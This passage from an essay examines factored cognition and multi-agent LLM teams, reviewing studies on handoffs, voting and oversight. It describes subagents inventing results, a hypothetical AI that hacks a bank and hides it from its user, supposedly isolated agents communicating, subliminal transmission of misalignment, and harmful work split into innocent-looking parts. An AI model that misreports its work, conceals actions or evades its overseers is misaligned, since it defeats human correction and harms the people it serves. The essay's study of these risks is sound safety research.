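| Every agent's facts went into its first message | 93% | 98% |

In the structured exchange, each agent gave one or two facts relevant to the decision and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and what was still uncertain. The bottom row shows that these models could combine the facts well once they had them, so the difficulty was in sharing the facts.

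That is encouraging for anyone who designs handoffs, but these tasks are unusual. Li and colleagues generated 200 candidates and kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. The results show that agents can fail in this way, but they are little evidence of how often agents do so in ordinary work. Disclosing eight facts is also easy, whereas an agent that has read ten thousand pages has to choose what to pass on and may not know which detail someone else needs. *Consilience* (2026) argues that a team should adapt as the discussion goes on, deciding when to ask for missing evidence, challenge a conclusion or stop. It also warns that a language model left to make those decisions freely may make them badly.

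### Which jobs a team does better

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used nine models and four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents never communicated and the software simply strung their answers together. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked to one another, or did both. Single agents and teams had the same tools, the same instructions and the same total computing budget. The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and of whichever kind of team did best:

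| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% |
| Computer administration | 34% | 35% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents because one can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can combine their reports. Work in Minecraft, a video game about building things, is harder to split because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and made the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third make the wall. Their messages used tokens that the agents could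 have used for the task. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent in Minecraft, and the kind whose members never communicated succeeded only 17 percent of the time.

That last team is a weak test of isolated workers, because it combined their answers without comparing them first. Kim and colleagues estimate that mistakes spread about 17 times as much in such teams as in a single agent, but they base this on the text in the agents' logs. Across all six sets of tasks, the isolated teams failed 63 percent of the time and single agents 53 percent, a much smaller difference.

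The equal budgets matter more for factored cognition. They make the comparison fair for someone with a fixed sum of money to spend, but Ought's hypothesis assumes that labor is plentiful. A team might make up the lost performance if each member had as much time as the single agent. On the Minecraft tasks, though, only the third worker would have had anything useful to do, even with unlimited time.

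Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar result, in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. As models improve, fewer of today's tasks may need a team, though people will presumably give the models harder tasks.

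In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent plans a search and several subagents carry out parts of it at the same time, each with its own context window. On Anthropic's internal test, the system did 90 percent better than a single agent using the same model as the lead. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic found that on a test of web research, the number of tokens an agent used explained most of the variation in performance, so the subagents may have helped mainly by reading more than would fit into one window. Anthropic advised against using such teams for jobs in which all the agents need the same context.

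Teams can also do well on a job with many dependencies if they can check their work against something outside the team. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, used about 50 agent workflows and one supervising engineer. Unlike the footbridge, the port had an existing version to serve as the standard. If the old and new versions give different results for the same input, a worker can see that something is wrong without understanding the whole design.

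### A million moves without a mistake

The most extreme success with small steps is on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to work out each move. Each call received the current arrangement of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and returned one move and the resulting arrangement.

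A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right has practically no chance of finishing such a puzzle unaided. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, the votes are independent, and there is only one tempting wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the chance of getting all $s$ moves right is

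$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and a required lead of $k = 3$ votes, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9 percent. With $p = 0.99$, which makes errors ten times as common, the chance falls to about 34 percent, but raising the required lead to four votes brings it back to about 99 percent. The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

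Voting works only if the copies don't all make the same mistake. In an earlier test of 10,000 moves, the model made no mistake twice on the same move. In the full run, some moves were harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced shared mistakes by throwing out answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from a model that had become confused. It is less clear how to reduce shared mistakes in a design problem, where a hundred copies of a model that tends to overlook corrosion may vote for the steel bolts.

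The *Towers of Hanoi* puzzle also avoids both of the losses that matter for research. The arrangement of the disks is a perfect summary, because nothing else about the first half million moves affects what comes next. Every prompt also included the strategy, which players have known for over a century. Meyerson and colleagues included it deliberately, to test whether models can carry out a plan without also testing whether they can think of one. They leave open how a system might find a good way to split a task by itself.

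Isolation has some value, because discarding the earlier steps keeps mistakes in them from misleading the model later, as *LEAD* (2026) describes. But a worker who never sees the earlier steps also can't notice that one of them was wrong. This mattered less in the Towers of Hanoi, where voting had already caught the mistakes, than it would in research, where people often discover a mistake months after making it because of something that happened in the meantime.

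### Sending numbers instead of words

If text loses too much, agents could send each other activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces to represent what the model has worked out so far. To write a message, the model has to convert its activations into text one token at a time. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits of information. A list of 4,096 activations with 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, although much of that is probably redundant.

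In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) combined activations from a middle layer of one model with those of another. They reported improvements of up to 27 percent over messages in ordinary language, while using less than a quarter of the compute. Other researchers have had one model pass on the stored activations for everything it has read, so that the next can continue roughly as if it had read the same text. This is easiest with copies of one model, because the same numbers represent the same thing in both. Different models need some way to translate one model's activations into the other's.

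Passing activations between agents could in principle carry some of the feel for a problem that no note captures, but people can't read them. A supervisor who finds "5.8 tonnes, joints not weighed" in a note can question it, correct it or ask the supplier, which nobody can do with 4,096 numbers. The sender could attach a summary in English, but the supervisor couldn't easily check that it matched what the next agent received. Ought wanted readable steps so that people could judge them, and people lose most of that ability when agents communicate in activations.

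In the test with scattered facts, plain English was enough once every agent had to list what it knew, so agents don't always need a wider channel than that.

### Six days of research

All these tasks had a known answer or at least a clear score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to the eight-month research problem. They took the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles the data it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, further computing for experiments, and web access. It could keep a research log and start subagents. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed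 what the agents wrote.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing setups and wrote complete papers. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and made narrower claims instead. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

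Some of this looks like loss at handoffs. Early on, the agents acknowledged explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, but they later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues partly attribute this to compaction. However, a software fault forced one agent to restart 14 times from its project files and a short summary, and the other only five times, yet their papers were about equally poor. Although these were only two runs on different questions, the agent with 14 restarts would probably have done visibly worse if lost context had been the main problem.

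The reviews point the same way. Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. This reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The main agent had the whole project at its disposal and answered mostly by adding caveats. It could also have given the question to a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but it rarely did. A worker with a narrow view saw what was wrong, and the one with the broad view didn't act on it. (Both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one.)

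Handoffs from subagents back to the main agent went better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught every case.

Agents can also keep notes without learning from them. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by the research organization Epoch AI in which several leading models played a complicated board game 30 times and could write down lessons after each attempt, but didn't get better. The next session can read in the notes that an opening failed, but somebody still has to work out why.

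Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on detecting changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol, this time dividing the work among several agents. The system found a dataset that had changed in the real world, whereas the first agent had mostly tested its ideas on artificial changes. But the new paper had many of the same faults, and the system spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The whole experiment covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Newer models may do better. For now, the results suggest that a research agent's biggest weakness is judging when an approach has failed and thinking of another, and better handoffs would not obviously fix that.

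### Many attempts or a divided problem?

Agents have had more success in mathematics. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a mathematician directs agents that search the literature, run calculations and try to prove theorems. In early tests, it helped researchers solve open problems and find papers they had overlooked. But the mathematician stays with the problem throughout, much as Gowers and Tao did with Polymath, so these results don't show that the agents could have succeeded without someone who understood the whole problem.

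The system also scored 48 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. This was a record in May 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the same tier. The two systems use different models, so we can't tell from these scores whether dividing the work helped.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Lean accepts a correct proof however it was found, so a verified proof doesn't show how the work was divided. The proof could have come from one long line of reasoning, or from ten thousand copies of the model that each tried the whole problem until one succeeded. Even the second case fits the view that a breakthrough needs one mind, since the successful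 copy had the entire problem in its context window. It would be different if one copy had written a blueprint and the others had each proved a lemma without seeing the rest, though the copy that wrote the blueprint might still have understood the whole proof. A discovery would support the strong form of factored cognition only if a record of what each copy read showed that none of them, including whichever one split up the problem, ever saw more than a small piece of it.

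## Whether expert workers defeat the safety reasons for narrow tasks

Ought hoped that workers with little memory and computation would have little room to hide anything from their supervisors. But someone who knows almost nothing about bridges will contribute very little to designing one. An experienced engineer would be far more useful in the same ten minutes, but she would also know which bolt to weaken and how to pass the change off as a way to save money. Hard problems may therefore require expert workers even when they are divided into small tasks, and if ignorance was what made the workers safe, using experts removes that protection.

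The dilemma is worse for language models, because a short context limits what a model reads but not what it learned in training. A copy given ten words about a bolt can still use extensive knowledge of metals, contracts and computer security. However, in the most detailed safety argument for narrow tasks, Christiano assumes that the workers mean well and limits what they read to protect them, so the argument doesn't depend on their ignorance.

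### Why an overseer might read only ten words

Christiano imagines many copies of himself working together. Once in a million days, one of them might feel an irresistible urge to cause destruction. Adding copies helps with this, since two are unlikely to feel the urge at once. Adding copies doesn't help if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the work, because every copy who read it would be persuaded. He calls such an input an attack. Threats can also be attacks, as can strange phrases that happen to confuse the reader.

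His solution is to show each overseer only simple inputs:

1. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest input that would corrupt an overseer.
2. The group splits every question into simpler ones until it reaches some complexity $k_0$, where the questions are too simple to split further.
3. There are few enough questions this simple that people can test them for attacks. If they find none, $k_0$ is below $k_A$.
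4. The group can then split any dangerous input into harmless pieces before anyone reads it. An attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one member, and an attack on a group of groups more complex still.

Christiano estimated that a person who tries a new question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, gets through about 200,000 a year. Ten people could try two million, and by looking for dangerous questions they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by choosing at random, so he thought it would be easy to test the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He felt "pretty safe" relying on a set of $10^8$ possible inputs to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with $10^{30}$, but he didn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear. These are guesses, but testing $10^{30}$ inputs is hopeless, since it would take one person $5 \times 10^{24}$ years.

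Picking one input from $10^8$ possibilities takes $\log_2 10^8$, or about 27 bits, and picking one from $10^{30}$ takes about 100. Saunders worked out roughly how much an overseer could read within each limit:

| Kind of input | $10^8$ possibilities | $10^{30}$ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 letters | 20 letters |
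| Pixels in 16 shades of gray | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Schemes that limit the overseer to a small fixed set of inputs are called low-bandwidth oversight. More words fit within such a limit if they are in ordinary English, because each word is partly predictable from the ones before it. "The deck is aluminum and weighs 5.8 tonnes" is eight words long and would roughly fit the safer limit. The fuller note about the footbridge, with its purpose, failed attempts, doubts and next step, has 68 words, which is too long even for the limit Christiano considered unsafe.

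Christiano illustrates the protection with an overseer who fails on seeing the words "not playing solitaire." In meta-execution, the overseer would get a pointer to a list of words, and a different copy of the overseer would read each one. The copies could work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the three words together. An attacker would have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, and they could make that harder by varying their wording at random. A misleading argument is harder to defuse, because somebody has to judge whether its conclusion follows. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't provide this security on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

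### Replacing the overseer with a table

Saunders points out that if an overseer can receive only $10^8$ different inputs, someone could record her answer to each one in a lookup table and use the table in her place. Recording the answers would take about 500 person-years at 30 seconds each. Any reason to doubt that many copies of this table could design a bridge is therefore also a reason to doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

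Using the table settles the dilemma in favor of safety. Even a treacherous expert could contribute only her replies to ten words at a time, and people could read every answer before using it, although this wouldn't show them how the answers combine. A thousand copies of a language model, each taking a second per answer, could fill in the whole table in about 28 hours. But the engineer couldn't use her feel for a design, just as the bilingual worker can make little use of her French if she never sees the whole sentence. In Saunders's view, people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and an AI trained this way would learn from that rather than really learning to reason from people.

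In high-bandwidth oversight, by contrast, the overseer can read freely for between 15 minutes and a day. She can use common sense and skills she can't put into words, and Saunders expected her solutions to be easier for people to understand. He also thought that people could already build some version of this, and that it might work for limited tasks over a limited time.

A worker may read something that corrupts her and pass it on. Suppose each of the 10,101 workers in Ought's thought experiment independently has a one-in-a-million chance of reading such a thing. The chance that at least one does is about 1 percent. Another layer of assistants would raise the number of workers to just over a million and the chance to 64 percent. A single corrupted worker may be enough if her answers pass what corrupted her to others.

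### Whether helpfulness survives in pieces

Limiting the overseer to short inputs may also damage the good intentions that the limit is meant to protect. Wei Dai's prize-winning objection was that people rely on tacit judgment to be corrigible, that is, helpful and open to correction. A person interprets a request using what she knows about the user and about people in general, then weighs it against the user's morals and, above all, the user's control over what happens. A worker who sees only a fragment of the request may not notice that it is ambiguous.

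For example, a user might ask an AI to make him some money, and it might secretly hack into a bank without realizing that this is against his morals. Christiano calls this a failure of competence that a competent agent would easily avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise stop it, or if it weakened the user's usual ways of correcting it. An AI can hack a bank out of ignorance, but it has to act deliberately to keep its user from finding out. Christiano therefore thinks people can more plausibly rule out incorrigible behavior than every kind of mistake.

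His distinction is useful, but it doesn't undo the bank's loss. Wei Dai replied that until an AI can model its user nearly as well as a typical person can, it will either refuse most requests or make far more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano didn't think such an AI would necessarily be much more dangerous than a human assistant. He agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities, but hoped the system would get better at this as it grew. Wei Dai also saw a problem with learning this ability from outside experts, because long conversations might expose them to corrupting arguments and short ones would leave out much of what they know.

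An expert worker would be safer than an ignorant one here. A strong language model that reads the whole request will usually see that the request doesn't cover bank robbery, so expertise removes much of Wei Dai's objection if the worker gets enough context to use that expertise.

A bad split can cause trouble even with expert workers. Christiano's example is a group that first asks what the user wants and then asks what behavior is best according to those values. Suppose one worker reports that the town wants its footbridge soon and at low cost. A second worker, asked for the best plan on that basis, suggests signing the contract before the next council meeting because the councillors might ask for changes. Neither worker meant to take control away from the town, but the second treated a guess about the town's wishes as the complete truth. Christiano would instead ask what to do given that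 this is only a best guess, which gives the worker a reason to check with the council. He wasn't sure that workers could do this at every step of a long task, but thought it looked doable.

### Good workers who can't steer

In the exchange MIRI published, Yudkowsky argues that workers' good intentions don't carry over to a system they don't understand. If Searle's Chinese room orders dinner, the man inside can't make it order a dish he likes. Similarly, kind and honest workers who do a calculation they don't understand can't tell whether its result will do good or harm. Letting them change a symbol whenever they thought it right wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know which symbol to change.

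Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. But he replies that misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures in the system", which push toward outcomes people don't want. He would start with weak agents that don't push toward such outcomes, combine them in ways that make them more capable without adding that pressure, and repeat. He concedes that if the workers end up running a harmful search without realizing it, the plan hasn't solved the original problem.

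This is a good reply to the idea that a large group must develop bad aims of its own, but it doesn't cover harms that nobody aims for, such as the overloaded footbridge. The harmful pressure can also be ordinary. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 with teams of agents running the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. One task asked for a plan to raise a regional bank's profits, a problem that a real lender had addressed with discriminatory loans.

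The teams did better at the business goals and worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the teams' consulting proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72. Single agents refused more often, but about 78 percent of the gap in the automated scores remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but the others ignored their e-mails and then stopped writing to them. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered ethics explicitly.

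With a better, newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed on the consulting tasks and a sepsis treatment task, but stayed the same on a news recommendation task. OpenAI's models mostly showed no such gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. The results show that a group can behave worse than a single copy of the same model, even when nobody intends it to. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Shen and colleagues chose tasks that would bring out the conflict.

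### Corruption before and during the work

The safety case for narrow tasks combines four claims: nobody can corrupt the worker, the worker can't infer the larger plan, it can't do much harm, and people can check its output. Suppose the workers are copies of one strong model, and each sees only a few hundred words about its own task.

A short context makes it harder to mislead a copy with a long argument. But the copies share the same weaknesses, so an input that corrupts one will probably corrupt the rest. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas and goals that spread between agents through ordinary messages. Agents also wrote them into files, where they remained after the agents' contexts were reset. Restarting a worker every ten minutes therefore gives little protection if it begins by reading such a file. The ideas did not spread to agents that had an explicit warning about them, so adding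 a warning may be an easy way to reduce this risk.

A narrow interface can help protect workers from social pressure. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), groups of agents settled into misaligned positions by conforming to one another, although each agent behaved well alone and passed standard safety tests. Invented opinions from supposed peers could also push a single agent into a misaligned position. Workers who see only facts about their task, and not one another's opinions, would avoid this pressure.

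Narrow inputs offer no protection if the model was already corrupt. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything else. A "student" model trained on the remaining lists sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal. Students can pick up a teacher's misaligned behavior in the same way.

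The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named the cat 3 percent of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87 percent of the time when training could change only a very small add-on to them. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest such add-on has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Feng and colleagues suggest that this limit favors simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be the simple way to imitate its numbers.

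Researchers disagree about how reliable the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile product of one training method. One of their student models mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers when the test opened with the same standing instruction as its training, but in only 13 percent when the test had no standing instruction. Feng and colleagues dispute that the method explains the effect, because other ways of limiting the changes to a student model also strengthened it, as did adding more lists. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard procedure passed on a simple preference in only one of four models and failed to pass on the more complex idea that AI is superior to humans.

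Misalignment may pass between models more easily than that result suggests. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had student models write all of their own training text, while a misaligned teacher model only scored how likely it found each word. The students became more strongly misaligned than students trained on text the teacher had written. They conclude that safe training of this kind depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data. They also found that training on good examples from almost any one subject and type of task restored alignment.

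In amplification, each new agent learns from answers that earlier versions of it helped to write, and subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. A hidden fault could therefore pass from one version to the next even if a careful reader found nothing wrong with any answer. The subliminal learning experiments didn't test amplification, and reading another worker's note doesn't change a copy's weights. But a worker may already have a fault from training, and screening the messages it receives wouldn't remove that fault.

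### Guessing the plan from a part

Christiano's measure of simplicity favors questions whose purpose the reader can't guess, but a strong model is good at guessing. If a question could come from any of a million equally likely projects, and each detail rules out half of those that remain, twenty details are enough to identify the project. A novice who reads "aluminum," "12-meter span" and "sea air" might learn little, but a model that has read thousands of engineering reports would probably think of a footbridge on the coast. Removing these details would keep the purpose hidden, but it would also leave the model with no reason to ask whether the bolts are steel.

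Workers might also learn about the plan from one another. In the July 2026 incident that METR reviewed, supposedly isolated agents communicated with each other. Copies of one model may not need to communicate, since each could predict the others' actions by considering what it would do in their place.

Keeping workers ignorant of the plan isn't always safer, because a worker that knows the purpose of its task can object to a harmful scheme as well as help with it. The narrow agents in Shen and colleagues' experiments had less opportunity to object because their tasks left out the conflict with ethics.

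### How much harm one worker can do

A copy that can only report a weight for the deck can do little harm directly, however much it knows about bridges. With access to the town's bank account, it could do a lot of harm in ten minutes. Limits on what a worker can access therefore protect people from both experts and novices, as long as the limits hold. A time limit gives less protection against an expert, who can do more in the same time.

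Small tasks can still add up to great harm, and none of the workers sees the combination. Shen and colleagues note that researchers have shown that people can get harmful work out of safe models by splitting it into innocent-looking parts.

Copies are also more likely than people to share the same faults. If 1 percent of human workers are dishonest, a group of 10,101 has about 100 dishonest members, and honest colleagues will see much of their work. If there is a 1 percent chance that a model is dishonest, there is a 1 percent chance that all 10,101 copies are. The average number of dishonest workers is the same in both cases, but if the model is dishonest, there may be no honest worker to notice.

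### Checking an expert's work

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program and see whether it works. It's much harder to confirm that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send cellphone signals. Small tasks make such tricks harder to hide, since ten lines of code have less room for them than ten thousand. But a short answer can still be hard to check. If an expert writes that a weld will hold in freezing weather, an overseer who knows nothing about welding can understand the claim without being able to tell whether it's true.

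Another copy of the model would know enough to check the weld, but it would share the first copy's blind spots and any hidden aims. It may also be careless. In one of Shen and colleagues' runs, an agent devised a strategy for recommending as much misinformation as possible. The agent that reviewed the strategy approved it without comment, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

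Christiano hoped to deal with hidden side effects by using an overseer that was smarter than the worker and had some insight into how the worker reached its answer. He also wanted ways to find situations where a worker was especially likely to fail. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

Expertise undermines checking least when there is an exact standard to check against. If Lean accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a hostile expert wrote it, as long as the theorem matches what people meant to prove. But a hostile expert could exploit anything the standard leaves out, such as the metals in the footbridge.
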